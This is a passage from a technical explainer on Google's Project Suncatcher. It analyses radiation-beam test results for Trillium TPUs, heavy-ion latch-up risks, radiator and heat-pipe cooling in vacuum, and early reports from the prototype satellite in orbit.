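Google calculates that a well-shielded TPU in low orbit would absorb 750 rad in five years, a dose that a strong proton beam can deliver in 45 seconds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used such a beam to find out how much radiation a Trillium TPU can absorb before it degrades, and how often individual protons cause errors.

### The beam and the test rig

Google tested a standard TPU system at the Crocker Nuclear Laboratory of the University of California, Davis. The laboratory's cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles along a widening spiral, produced 67 MeV protons. The beam passed through an opening 8 centimeters across, which made it wide enough to cover the whole TPU package evenly, including the HBM stacks beside the processor.

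The team varied the beam's intensity from about 2 rad a minute to about 1,000. Google calculated a dose of 150 rad a year in orbit, so the weakest beam delivered nearly five days' worth of radiation every minute, and the strongest more than six years' worth. A strong beam quickly shows whether a chip survives a lifetime's dose. But at full strength it would cause a silent error in Trillium about once a second, so counting separate errors requires a weaker beam.

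The chips needed their heat sinks to run at full power. The main heat sink, on top of the chip, would have obstructed the protons, so the team irradiated the chips from below. The protons crossed about a millimeter of aluminum chassis, a second heat sink and the circuit board before reaching the silicon. The team modified the second heat sink so that the whole chip was exposed evenly, and used radiation-sensitive film to confirm that most of the protons got through.

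A wide beam hits every part of the package at once, which makes it hard to tell which part caused an error. *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs* (2021) describes neutron-beam tests of several Nvidia GPUs. On the older K40, the memory chips sit elsewhere on the board, so a beam 2 centimeters wide could miss them. In the newer V100, the HBM shares a package with the processor, so the beam can't avoid it. When the researchers switched off the V100's error correction, they stored three copies of the data and used the majority value.

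Google's team used three kinds of software to distinguish the beam's effects on different parts of the hardware. Memory stress tests wrote patterns into the HBM and read them back. Compute tests kept the multiplying units busy but made little use of the HBM. Transformer tests ran a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, from start to finish. The memory tests logged errors and carried on, while the compute and transformer tests stopped at the first significant error so the team could record the dose up to that point.

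### Damage that builds up with dose

The HBM was the part most sensitive to accumulated dose. Its stress tests began to show irregularities after 2 krad, almost three times the five-year requirement and about 13 years' worth in orbit at Google's calculated rate. All the other tests, including the transformer, still ran correctly at 15 krad, the highest dose tested, which would take a hundred years to accumulate at the same rate. The team found no permanent failure it could attribute to the dose. Beals called the results promising.

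However, only one chip reached 15 krad. If half of all Trillium chips failed before that dose, one tested chip would still have an even chance of surviving. To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of chips survive, engineers would have to test 29 without a failure. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do not state how many chips they tested at lower doses. Radiation tolerance can also vary between production batches, which matters when launching thousands of chips.

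Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do not describe the HBM irregularities in detail, but earlier work by Nvidia researchers suggests a possible cause. For *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, they put HBM2, an older generation of the same memory, in an intense neutron beam and traced unexpected intermittent errors to damaged memory cells. HBM stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh it many times a second. A damaged cell leaks faster and sometimes loses its bit before the next refresh.

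The Nvidia researchers treated these errors as an artifact of the test, which is reasonable for GPUs on the ground, where there are few natural neutrons. A satellite's memory would suffer proton damage, but over years instead of minutes, and some damaged cells would recover in that time. If the same mechanism caused Trillium's irregularities, the beam may have made the HBM look somewhat worse than it would be after slow exposure to the same dose. A gamma-ray test could help identify the cause, because gamma rays deposit an ionizing dose but displace very few atoms in the silicon.

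The speed of the exposure matters for other parts too. Some of the charge trapped in a chip's insulating layers escapes over days or months, so a rapid test usually overstates the damage to ordinary digital logic. But certain analog circuits, including many voltage regulators, can degrade more when the dose arrives slowly. A TPU needs a steady supply voltage, so a fast beam test of the chip does not show that the whole board would last.

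### Errors from single protons

The most common fault was silent data corruption, which occurred once every 14.4 to 20 rad, depending on the workload, and about once every 17 rad for a typical transformer. Uncorrectable errors in the HBM occurred once every 44 rad. The TPU itself crashed only about once every 5 krad. The team also irradiated the host computer. Its processor crashed or rebooted once every 450 rad, and its memory caused a crash or reboot once every 400 rad.

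The HBM average is based on 203 errors, far more events than the TPU crash average. Random counts vary by roughly their square root, here about 14, so the HBM average should be accurate to within about 7 percent, apart from any flaws in the test itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give no count for the TPU crashes, but at one crash per 5 krad, the chip that received 15 krad would have crashed three times. A count of three is compatible with a true rate nearly three times as high, or only a fifth as high.

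To predict errors in a particular orbit, engineers convert these averages into cross-sections. In this beam, a dose of 1 rad corresponds to about 7.9 million protons passing through each square centimeter. If an event occurs once every D rad, it occurs once for every 7.9 million × D protons per square centimeter. The cross-section σ is the inverse of that number:

σ = 1 / (7.9 × 10⁶ × D) ≈ 1.27 × 10⁻⁷ / D cm² per chip

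At 17 rad per event, silent corruption has a cross-section of 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ square centimeters, which means one error for about every 134 million protons passing through each square centimeter of the chip. A proton can cause a silent error at any of a vast number of places, but very rarely does. The error rate is the same as if the chip had a single sensitive spot, about 0.9 micrometers on a side, where every proton caused an error.

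The table gives the cross-section for each type of event and multiplies the error rates by 150 rad a year.

| Event | Dose per event | Cross-section (cm²) | Events per year in orbit | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent corruption, typical transformer | 17 rad | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.8 | 6 weeks |
| Uncorrectable HBM error | 44 rad | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 | 3.5 months |
| TPU crash | 5,000 rad | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.03 | 33 years |
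| Host interrupt, processor | 450 rad | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.33 | 3 years |
| Host interrupt, memory | 400 rad | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.38 | 2.7 years |

The two kinds of host interrupt add up to about 0.7 a year, or one every 17 months. That is more than 20 times the crash rate of a single TPU, but with automatic restarts the interrupts would waste little computing time.

Silent errors are harder to manage. Van Berkel writes that error-correcting codes, or procedures for detecting and recovering from errors, can deal with single-event effects. Trillium has to rely mostly on the procedures. Some results in the beam tests were wrong even though the HBM had reported no uncorrectable error, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that most errors began in the logic and the on-chip SRAM. They are probably right, but the HBM may have contributed a few. When three or more bits flip together, the pattern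 can look like a single flip to an error-correcting code, which then changes the wrong bit without reporting an uncorrectable error.

A single particle can also corrupt more than one value. *Thinking Inside the Box* reports tests of tensor processing units in neutron, proton and heavy-ion beams, with total exposure equal to more than 1,000 years in space. The faults corrupted rectangular blocks of the chips' output tables, whereas conventional models of radiation errors assume a single flipped bit. Google's figures give the number of events but not how many values each one corrupted.

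### The missing count of corrected errors

The beam tests give no reliable count of the HBM errors that the error-correcting code repaired. The memory's firmware reports single-bit corrections only when they exceed a threshold, which the manufacturer sets and users can't change. Google therefore could not calculate the ratio of corrected errors to those the code detected but could not correct.

That ratio would help to show whether the beam's unnatural intensity caused the uncorrectable errors. Suppose the HBM protects its data in groups of 64 bits, and a proton flips one bit in a group. If a second proton flips another bit in that group before the memory repairs the first, the error-correcting code can report the error but not correct it. In orbit, the memory would almost always repair the first flip long before a second proton hit the same group.

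Trillium's 32 gigabytes of HBM contain about 4 billion such groups. If flips landed at random, roughly 90,000 would have to accumulate uncorrected before two were likely to share a group. That seems a lot for a dose of a few dozen rad, so most of the 203 uncorrectable errors probably came from single protons that upset several neighboring bits or the memory's control circuits. Such errors would also happen in orbit. A count of the corrected errors would help test this explanation.

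The missing count would also be a problem in orbit, because a rising number of corrections is an early sign that memory cells are wearing out. With the threshold in place, the first sign operators see could be an error that stops the model.

### One bad answer in three million

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that radiation would spoil about one inference in 3 million if a TPU performed one inference a second. At that rate, the chip would complete about 31.6 million inferences a year. With 8.8 silent corruptions a year, one inference in 3.6 million would be bad. The most sensitive workload, at 14.4 rad per event, would have 10.4 corruptions a year, or one bad inference in 3 million. The least sensitive would have one in 4.2 million.

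The share of wrong answers depends as much on the length of an inference as on the error rate. A chip that takes a minute per answer would get about one in 60,000 wrong, because each answer is exposed to radiation for 60 times as long as a one-second answer. The number of errors per year would be the same. For a fleet, the number of errors over time is more useful than the share of wrong answers. A fleet of 1,000 TPUs running continuously would produce about one silent corruption an hour.

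The errors would cluster in passes through the South Atlantic Anomaly. An operator could schedule less important work for those passes, or run calculations twice and compare the results. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the error rate is probably acceptable for inference but want further study of training.

The prototype satellite is poorly suited to checking the predicted rate of silent corruptions. *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) announced the first AI response from a data-center TPU in orbit, but the satellite runs one TPU at a time in short bursts. At the predicted rate, a chip that computes for a tenth of a year would produce only 0.9 silent corruptions on average.

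Google's estimate also assumes that each event spoils only one inference. The transformer test stopped at the first significant error, so it could not show whether the next inference would have been correct. Tests of two smaller accelerators suggest that it usually would be, with some troublesome exceptions.

Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues (2024), in *EdgeCortix SAKURA-I Machine-Learning, PCIe Accelerator SEE Proton Test*, report how NASA tested a low-power AI accelerator with 200 MeV protons at a cancer-therapy center. The chip repeatedly looked for objects in photographs while it was in the beam. The researchers sorted 126 runs by what went wrong:

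| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| No error | 17 |
| Brief change in the output, objects still correctly identified | 67 |
| Brief misidentification | 1 |
| Lasting change, objects still correctly identified | 5 |
| Lasting misidentification | 3 |
| Functional interrupt | 33 |

In the brief misidentification, the model labeled two birds as both "bird" and "hot dog". Brief errors disappeared at the next inference, probably because the chip reloaded the model's data from memory outside the beam. Trillium would have no such protected copy in orbit, because radiation there also reaches its HBM. The lasting errors continued after the host sent fresh data and ended only when the researchers switched the computer off and on.

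A more recent test produced a longer series of wrong answers. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes an accelerator built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading new settings. In a beam of 20 to 58 MeV protons, the accelerator had seven interruptions and two silent corruptions. During one of the corruptions, it gave the same wrong label to 39 images in a row. The process kept running at normal speed, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. The series ended only because a scheduled reload of the chip's settings interrupted it.

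All nine faults occurred with the wider of two beams, which covered the memory and other parts of the board as well as the main chip. The experimenters centered the narrower beam on the main chip, but according to *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, it was still 25 millimeters wide and may have hit the edge of the memory package. The two beams also differed in dose and in when the experimenters used them, so the pattern does not prove that the memory caused the faults.

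An FPGA may be more prone to lasting errors than a TPU, because a particle can alter the stored settings that define its circuits. Even so, the TPU error rate depends heavily on the assumption that each silent corruption spoils only one inference. If each spoiled 39, the number of wrong labels in the FPGA test, the rate would rise from one in 3.6 million to about one in 92,000. Roffe and colleagues suggest checking for errors by mixing in some images whose correct labels are known. This would reveal a lasting fault but would usually miss one that affects a single answer.

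### Proton energy in the beam and in orbit

Protons of 67 MeV can travel through about 18 millimeters of aluminum or 6.5 millimeters of copper. They would have reached the chip with about 45 MeV if the chassis, heat sink and board used up half of that distance, or about 30 MeV if they used up three-quarters. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues state that the energy at the chip was below 67 MeV and varied, but they do not estimate it. Collisions in the heat sink also added neutrons and gamma rays.

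Many of the protons behind a satellite's shielding have energies above 100 MeV. They can knock more energetic fragments out of the nuclei they hit, and a chip's cross-section typically rises with proton energy before it levels off. The beam may therefore have produced fewer errors per proton than the radiation in orbit would.

Counting errors per rad adds to this bias. A fast proton deposits less energy than a slow one because it spends less time near each atom, so it takes more fast protons to deliver 1 rad. In silicon, 1 rad takes about 4 million protons per square centimeter at 30 MeV and about 11 million at 100 MeV. Each rad in orbit therefore brings more protons, and more chances of an error, than a rad in the beam. Protons that have almost stopped have the opposite effect, because they leave dense tracks and can upset some modern memory cells directly. If the beam contained an unusually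 large share of them, the test would have overstated the error rate.

For a chip like Trillium, these differences could plausibly change the predicted number of errors by about a factor of two, but they are unlikely to raise the 8.8 silent corruptions a year to hundreds. A second test at 200 MeV, the energy NASA used for the SAKURA-I, would reduce the uncertainty, because protons at that energy lose only a small part of it in a heat sink and a circuit board.

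### Heavy ions and latch-up

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report no test with heavy ions, which are nuclei heavier than helium's. Heavy ions are rare in orbit, but a single one can destroy the chip, which protons may never do in a beam test.

The usual cause is latch-up. In ordinary chips, neighboring regions of silicon with different added impurities form unintended switches between the power supply and ground. These switches are normally off, but a dense trail of charge can turn one on, and the current flowing through it then keeps it on after the trail has gone. Only cutting the power stops the current, and if the current is large enough, it can melt the wiring before the power is cut.

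Whether a particle triggers latch-up depends largely on its linear energy transfer (LET), the energy it deposits per unit of distance, which engineers usually divide by the material's density and give in MeV·cm²/mg. A 67 MeV proton has an LET of only about 0.008. When it hits a silicon nucleus, the fragments can reach about 15 but travel only a very short distance. An iron nucleus among the cosmic rays can reach almost 30 and penetrate the full depth of the circuit. A chip that latches up only above 20 could therefore pass a long proton test and still fail in orbit.

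Roffe and colleagues made the same point after their proton test of the SAKURA-I caused no permanent damage, writing that "heavy-ion testing will be needed to perform a true survival test". NASA later ran heavy-ion tests on that chip and on its successor, the SAKURA-II, which performs 60 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and uses about 8 watts (Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues, 2025, *EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Machine-Learning Accelerator SEE Heavy Ion Test Report*).

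Heavy ions at the energy used in this test travel only a short distance through solid material, so a laboratory opened the chip's package and thinned the silicon to 100 micrometers, about the thickness of a sheet of paper. Compressed air cooled the chip during the test. The researchers used ions up to xenon, with a linear energy transfer of 40.9, and exposed the chip to more than 10 million ions per square centimeter. They saw no latch-up or permanent damage. With zero events at that exposure, the cross-section for latch-up is below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ square centimeters with 95 percent confidence.

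The chip sometimes stopped responding, mostly because of faults in its connection to the host. From these interrupts, NASA calculated about 0.94 in seven years for a near-polar orbit at 800 kilometers. Protons account for almost all of that total, and direct hits by heavy ions for only 0.0002. This split looks doubtful, because NASA's report also gives 0.25 interrupts from direct hits for a year near the Moon, nearly 10,000 times the yearly rate in low orbit. The Earth's magnetic field offers some protection in a near-polar orbit, but far less than a factor of 10,000. During the worst week of a solar storm, the report's rates for the two places differ only by a factor of four. If that factor applied throughout, heavy ions would add about 0.4 interrupts to the seven-year total.

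The SAKURA-II results are encouraging for AI accelerators in general, but they don't rule out latch-up in a TPU. SAKURA-II's main memory was outside the beam, so the test provides no information about main memory, let alone HBM. Trillium also has much more circuitry than SAKURA-II. Its core logic is probably not the greatest concern, because modern logic runs on less than a volt, which is often too little to sustain latch-up. HBM and the circuits that connect a chip to the outside use higher voltages, and the power converters on the board use even higher ones.

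Spacecraft engineers often guard against latch-up with a circuit that cuts the power when the current jumps. This is harder with a large accelerator. A chip that uses 200 watts at 0.8 volts draws 250 amps, and its current rises and falls sharply as it works. A latch-up that adds one amp could damage a small part of the chip while barely changing the total current.

Beam tests of data-center GPUs do little to fill the gap, because most of them simulate the radiation found at ground level. In *Response of HPC hardware to neutron radiation at the dawn of exascale*, for example, researchers exposed Nvidia's A100, V100 and T4 GPUs to neutrons from two radioactive sources. Neutrons, like fast protons, disturb a chip mainly through the fragments of nuclei they hit, so neutron tests also fail to reproduce the effects of the heaviest cosmic rays.

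Results for one chip are most useful for others made in the same way. The SAKURA-I and SAKURA-II had almost identical interrupt rates in heavy-ion beams, as Roffe and colleagues expected, because the chips share a manufacturing process. A TPU generation made with a different process from Trillium's would need its own tests. More data on advanced chips may come from a collaboration between Indiana University and the Belgian research center imec. According to Move the Needle's *Indiana University and imec to test chips for space radiation* (2026), imec will supply advanced components for the university to irradiate, and the partners plan to publish their findings.

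Testing Trillium with heavy ions would be awkward at an ordinary facility. Thinning the processor would interfere with its cooling, and ions that stop in the top silicon layers of an HBM stack would leave the lower ones untested. Ions with much higher energies can pass through a complete package. The European HEARTS project is developing two facilities for testing with these ions, at CERN near Geneva and at the GSI research center in Germany. In late 2025, 16 companies and institutes used more than 200 hours of beam time at the CERN facility, according to Accelerating News' *HEARTS’ CERN facility completes second successful radiation testing campaign*.

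## Thermal-vacuum tests and cooling without air

In the proton-beam tests, heat sinks cooled Trillium by warming the air around them, which is impossible in orbit. Space is cold, but SatNews' *The “Physics Wall”* (2026) points out that a vacuum is a near-perfect insulator. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues plan to use heat pipes and radiators to keep the TPUs at their normal operating temperatures.

### From the chip to the radiator

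The first obstacle is the joint between the chip and the metal that cools it. Two surfaces that look flat touch only at scattered high points. On the ground, air in the gaps carries some of the heat across, but in a vacuum the gaps carry almost none. Engineers fill them with a soft, heat-conducting paste or pad, called a thermal interface material. If the chip gives off 500 watts through a layer of typical good paste 0.1 millimeters thick and 8 square centimeters in area, it would be about 12 °C hotter than the metal on the other side.

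The heat then has to travel to the radiator, perhaps half a meter away. A solid copper bar could carry 500 watts that far with a temperature drop of 10 °C, but it would weigh about 280 kilograms. A heat pipe weighs far less because vapor carries the heat. Liquid in the pipe absorbs heat as it evaporates at the hot end. The vapor flows to the cold end, where the pressure is slightly lower, and releases the heat as it condenses. Evaporating a fifth of a gram of water each second is enough to absorb 500 watts.

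On Earth, gravity can bring the liquid back to the hot end. In orbit, the pipe relies on capillary action, the effect that draws water into a paper towel. According to a University of Hawaii textbook, spacecraft heat pipes typically have an aluminum body with narrow grooves that draw the liquid along. Ammonia is a common working fluid because it stays liquid far below the freezing point of water. If the chip produces heat faster than the grooves can return liquid, the hot end dries out and heats up quickly.

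Agüera y Arcas and colleagues prefer passive methods such as this one for their reliability, although a pump can move more heat over longer distances.

### How much heat a radiator can emit

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

P = εσAT⁴

A is the area in square meters, and T is the temperature in kelvins, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. Emissivity, ε, is how much heat the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter at the same temperature. It is 1 for a perfect emitter and about 0.9 for white paint. At 50 °C, or 323 kelvins, one side of a painted panel emits about 555 watts per square meter, so radiating 1 kilowatt takes at least 1.8 square meters, about the area of two refrigerator doors.

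| Radiator temperature | Heat emitted per square meter | Area for 1 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 285 W | 3.5 m² |
| 20 °C | 375 W | 2.7 m² |
| 50 °C | 555 W | 1.8 m² |
| 85 °C | 840 W | 1.2 m² |

The heat a radiator emits depends on its surface as well as its temperature. Polished aluminum has an emissivity of about 0.05 and would emit only about 30 watts per square meter at 50 °C. Paint raises the emissivity, but it can darken or flake in orbit. Fraunhofer's *Efficiently Cooling Satellite Components in Space* (2026) describes how researchers are using very short laser pulses to give metal a fine texture that raises its emissivity without a coating.

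A radiator also absorbs heat from outside. Sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter in orbit, and even white paint absorbs roughly a fifth of it, or 270 watts, which would cancel almost half of what the panel emits at 50 °C. In a dawn–dusk orbit, the radiator can avoid this by facing away from the Sun. It would still be at an angle to the Earth and, at a height of 650 kilometers, would absorb about 50 watts per square meter of the Earth's infrared light. That leaves about 505 watts of net cooling per square meter and raises the area needed to shed 1 kilowatt to 2 square meters.

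These figures assume the whole radiator is at one temperature. A real panel is cooler between its heat pipes and so emits less. The chip also has to be hotter than the panel for heat to flow from one to the other. If the temperature drops 12 °C across the interface material and 10 °C along the pipes, the chip's surface must be at least 72 °C when the radiator is at 50 °C.

### The thermal-vacuum test

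Google tested the finished satellite in a thermal-vacuum chamber before launch. The evidence is a Google photograph that NPR published with a caption explaining that the chamber simulates the environment in space. Neither NPR nor Rojas reports the temperatures, how long the test lasted or whether the TPUs were running.

In a thermal-vacuum test, engineers seal the satellite in a steel chamber and pump out the air. The Southwest Research Institute (SwRI) in Texas has a 12-foot chamber that takes about an hour to pump out. Cold walls simulate deep space, and lamps or heaters supply the heat that would come from the Sun and the Earth. The engineers run the satellite in the hottest and coldest conditions they expect, waiting each time for the temperatures to settle.

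Engineers use thermal-vacuum tests to check whether their computer model of the satellite predicts the right temperatures and whether the hardware still works after repeated heating and cooling. If the chip runs hotter than predicted, the interface material may not be making full contact, or a heat pipe may be carrying less than its rated load. Commercial boards can also have problems in a vacuum that no test in air would reveal. Plastics and greases release vapors that can settle on cameras and solar cells, and small parts that normally lose their heat to the surrounding air can overheat even when the main chip is cool.

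Gravity affects how heat pipes perform in the chamber. If the hot end of a pipe is lower than the cold end, gravity helps the liquid return, and the pipe performs better than it will in orbit. If the hot end is higher, gravity may stop the pipe from working. Engineers try to keep the pipes level, which is difficult when a satellite's pipes run in several directions.

The chamber test shows at least that Google checked the whole cooling system, with the real radiators and structure. A temperature record from the test would show how much thermal margin the TPUs had at the end of a burst. Google could then compare that record with temperatures from orbit, where the satellite experiences real sunlight, heat from the Earth and weightlessness.

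### Why the TPUs run in bursts

A satellite can run a chip that produces heat faster than its radiator can emit it, as long as the chip stops before it overheats. The metal around the chip stores the excess heat and releases it afterward. Google has not published how much power one TPU and its host draw on this satellite, but 500 watts is plausible. At that power, they would release 600,000 joules in 20 minutes. Warming a kilogram of aluminum by 1 °C takes about 900 joules, so 22 kilograms of aluminum could absorb all of it while warming by 30 °C.

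The radiator can then release the stored heat over the rest of the orbit. A satellite at 650 kilometers circles the Earth in about 98 minutes, so one burst per orbit produces an average heat load of only about 100 watts. A fifth of a square meter of shaded radiator could emit that much at 50 °C, though a real design would need somewhat more area because the stored heat would leave more slowly as the metal cooled. Running the same chip continuously at 50 °C would take a full square meter.

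Melting a solid stores more heat per kilogram than warming a metal. According to Solar Daily (2025), a team led by Mickey Clemon, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, put wax inside heat sinks so that it melts at the normal working temperature of electronics. The wax stays at nearly the same temperature while it melts, so the electronics can run safely for longer. About 3 kilograms of paraffin wax could absorb the 600,000 joules in the example. But wax conducts heat poorly, so it needs metal fins to spread the heat, which add mass. Parks (2025) reports in *Researchers take heat sink experiments to space* that the Illinois team is running its experiments on a satellite in orbit.

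Published accounts disagree about why Suncatcher's TPUs can run only for short periods. On launch day, NPR reported that they ran for 15 minutes at a time because of "heat management constraints". A month later, TechCrunch reported a limit of about 20 minutes, with only one TPU running at a time. Stanciuc, summarizing the TechCrunch report, attributes both limits to the satellite's 1-kilowatt power supply. *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, also gives a limit of 20 minutes but attributes it to heat.

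Some of the disagreement may come from retelling. *Перший супутник для центру обробки даних Google працює онлайн і пише вірші* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, attributes the limit to the TPU's energy consumption, which could mean either that the satellite runs short of electricity or that the chip gives off too much heat.

A shortage of power explains why only one TPU runs at a time, but it explains a time limit only if the satellite draws on a battery during the burst. Stanciuc's article suggests that it does, citing a statement by Omar Sanseviero, who works on Gemma at Google DeepMind, that the model ran on stored solar energy. If the whole satellite drew 1.3 kilowatts during a 20-minute burst while its panels supplied 1 kilowatt, the battery would have to supply 100 watt-hours, about the capacity of a large laptop battery. A battery of this size is compatible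 with NPR's statement that the satellite needs no heavy batteries.

Heat and power could therefore both be limiting the bursts. NPR and Stanciuc do not attribute their explanations to anyone at Google. In the company's post before the launch, Beals called cooling "a crucial research challenge", which makes heat a likely reason but does not explain either figure. The change from 15 to 20 minutes could reflect temperatures measured in orbit, a more cautious estimate before launch, or rounding. Readings of the chip's temperature and the battery's charge at the end of a burst would show whether heat, power or both are the limit.

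### Heating and cooling cycles

A satellite in an ordinary low orbit passes through Earth's shadow about 15 times a day. A dawn–dusk orbit avoids this for most of the year, so one side of the satellite stays hot and the other cold, both at fairly steady temperatures.

The exception comes around one of the solstices, when the tilt of the Earth's axis puts the Sun far enough from its usual angle to the orbit that the Earth blocks it briefly on every lap. For an orbit at 650 kilometers, this eclipse season lasts about three months, and the longest eclipses last about 20 minutes. The season centers on June or December, depending on whether the satellite crosses the equator northbound at dawn or at dusk. A thin solar panel can cool by more than 100 °C in 20 minutes of darkness. The electronics inside cool much less because they are heavier and better insulated. The satellite cannot generate electricity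 in the shadow, so its operators would probably avoid running a TPU then.

Switching on and off probably changes the TPUs' temperature in more important ways than eclipses do. A chip that ran one burst per orbit would go through about 5,400 temperature cycles in a year, compared with about 1,300 eclipses. If Google divides the bursts evenly among the four TPUs, each would go through about 1,350 cycles. A busy TPU in a data center goes through fewer large cycles because it can stay warm for days or weeks.

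Each cycle strains the solder because the materials it joins expand by different amounts. For each degree of warming, a typical circuit board grows by about 16 millionths of its length, silicon by less than 3 millionths, and a chip package by an amount in between. In a package 50 millimeters square, the corner solder balls are about 35 millimeters from the center. If the package expands by 5 millionths per degree less than the board, warming both by 50 °C moves the board about 9 micrometers farther than the package at each corner. This distorts a solder ball 0.4 millimeters tall by about 2 percent.

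Solder deforms slightly with each temperature cycle and does not fully recover. After enough cycles, a crack forms and grows, sooner if launch vibration has already started it. The package and the board are rarely at the same temperature, which can either increase or reduce the distortion. The joints inside the package connect materials with a larger difference in expansion, but manufacturers surround these joints with a stiff resin that spreads the load.

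The number of cycles that solder survives falls steeply as the temperature swing grows. A simple version of the Coffin–Manson relation, which engineers use to estimate this kind of fatigue, is:

N ∝ 1 / (ΔT)²

N is the number of cycles to failure and ΔT is the temperature swing. Halving the swing makes the joints last about four times as long. Engineers can also use the relation to speed up a ground test by using larger temperature swings. By this rule, 5,400 cycles of 30 °C cause about as much wear as 490 cycles of 100 °C, which a laboratory could run in three weeks at one cycle an hour. The comparison is approximate because the exponent varies with the solder and the time spent at high temperature also matters. Google could run such a test on a few spare boards until they failed.

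Running the chip in bursts therefore keeps it from overheating but puts it through more temperature cycles. Adding metal or wax would reduce the temperature swing. A heater could also keep the chip warm between bursts, but it would use electricity and give the radiator more heat to remove.

### Continuous running and larger satellites

Сизов reports that Google's current tests will examine how the chips work under thermal stress. The bursts will show whether the interface material and heat pipes work in orbit, because the temperature difference between the chip and its surroundings levels off within minutes. The metal and radiator around the chip take much longer to warm. If 22 kilograms of aluminum shared its heat with a 1-square-meter radiator, it would warm only about a third of the way to its final temperature in 20 minutes and take more than two hours to get close.

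A burst could therefore end while the chip was still cool, even if continuous running would overheat it. It would also reveal little about slow problems, such as interface paste creeping out of the joint. Because only one TPU runs at a time, the satellite can't show what happens when neighboring chips heat each other. Short runs also record fewer radiation errors than continuous running would.

*Space-CIM* (Mugdho, Hasan and Wang, 2026) simulated a data-center chip running continuously with too small a radiator. The modeled chip was a GPU much like Nvidia's A100, which uses up to 400 watts, including 80 watts for its six HBM stacks. The processor had to stay below 95 °C and the memory below 85 °C. Hot memory cells need refreshing more often, which leaves less time for reading data. At 85 °C, the HBM could deliver only about 73 percent of its normal bandwidth.

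The researchers gave this GPU a radiator that could remove 200 watts at 85 °C. The processor and memory overheated even when the chip stayed within 200 watts. The processor concentrates heat in a small area and warms the memory stacks next to it, so the average temperature of the package is a poor guide to the temperature of its hottest parts. A radiator at 85 °C also can't hold the memory below 85 °C, because heat flows only from hotter to colder material. To stay within its limits, the GPU had to cut its clock frequency by more than half, which reduces its peak speed by the same proportion.

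Mugdho and colleagues then compared the GPU with compute-in-memory chips, which do multiplications inside the memory cells and so move less data. These designs spread their heat more evenly, and in the simulations they performed over 10 to 40 times as many operations per second as the GPU when cooling was limited. This is partly because the GPU needs 100 watts even at its lowest speed, so a very small radiator leaves it almost idle. The compute-in-memory chips were only simulated designs, whereas the GPU, an A100, is a commercial product.

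They cautiously assumed that a radiator would shed 100 watts per square meter, far less than the 840 watts that an ideal panel with an emissivity of 0.9 emits at 85 °C. Uneven temperatures, aging and absorbed heat would explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it for a shaded radiator. The difference matters for the satellites that Google eventually wants, which would carry dozens of TPUs each. Two dozen TPUs at an assumed 500 watts each would produce 12 kilowatts of heat. Shedding it would take 24 square meters of radiator at 505 watts per square meter, but 120 square meters at 100 watts per square meter, which is nearly three times the 44 square meters of solar panels needed to power the TPUs.

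A radiator of either size would have to fold for launch, and heat would have to travel farther to reach it. Hughes, an engineering manager at the manufacturer Advanced Cooling Technologies, proposes loop heat pipes, which send vapor and liquid through separate tubes and work over longer distances without a mechanical pump. Cost and long delivery times have limited their use on small satellites. Hughes describes two designs that connect the pipes to radiators unfolded in orbit. An unfolded panel can emit heat from both faces, so it needs about half as much metal for the same radiating area, as long as neither face is in sunlight.

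In a cluster, a neighboring satellite can also block part of a radiator's view of cold space and shine its own infrared light on the radiator. At the 100 to 200 meter spacing in Google's example, the effect would be small. A satellite with a surface of 100 square meters, seen face-on from 100 meters away, would take up about 0.3 percent of the radiator's view. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues raise the problem for denser formations.

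They expect that a mature design would combine the computer, radiator and power supply in one structure. A patent that Google received on 10 November 2026 describes such a module, according to Nebula's *Google patents satellite module with built-in AI chip and solar cooling*. Its solar panel has cells on one side and power wiring on the other, with an AI accelerator next to it. Heat pipes in a separate layer spread the accelerator's heat and radiate it away. The heat would travel only a short distance, and each added square meter of solar panel would come with its own radiator.

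A rough energy balance suggests this could work. A panel that absorbs 90 percent of the sunlight takes in about 1,225 watts per square meter, of which about 270 might become electricity. The chips turn that electricity back into heat, so the module must emit all 1,225 watts. If it radiated from both faces with an emissivity of 0.9 and spread its heat perfectly, it would settle at about 58 °C, or about 64 °C with the Earth's infrared light included. The panel would then be about 20 °C below the 85 °C limit that Mugdho and colleagues used for HBM. That margin is slightly smaller than the 22 °C temperature drop across the interface material and heat pipe in the earlier example.

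## Observations from the satellite in orbit

The satellite has sent AI-generated answers back to Earth, so at least one of its four TPUs survived the launch and works in orbit. Tests of the chips under heat and radiation were due to follow, but no figures for errors, chip temperatures or radiation dose appear to have been published by early December 2026. Google hopes to run the satellite for a year, and the proton-beam results allow a rough estimate of how much Google could learn in that time.

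### First contact and the first answer

Google made contact with the satellite soon after its launch on 1 October and said it was operating as expected, according to Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026). This early in a mission, "operating as expected" usually means a satellite has power, a working radio and control over which way it points, so the statement is not yet evidence that the TPUs worked. Google planned to collect data on physical stress, radiation and temperature over the following weeks.

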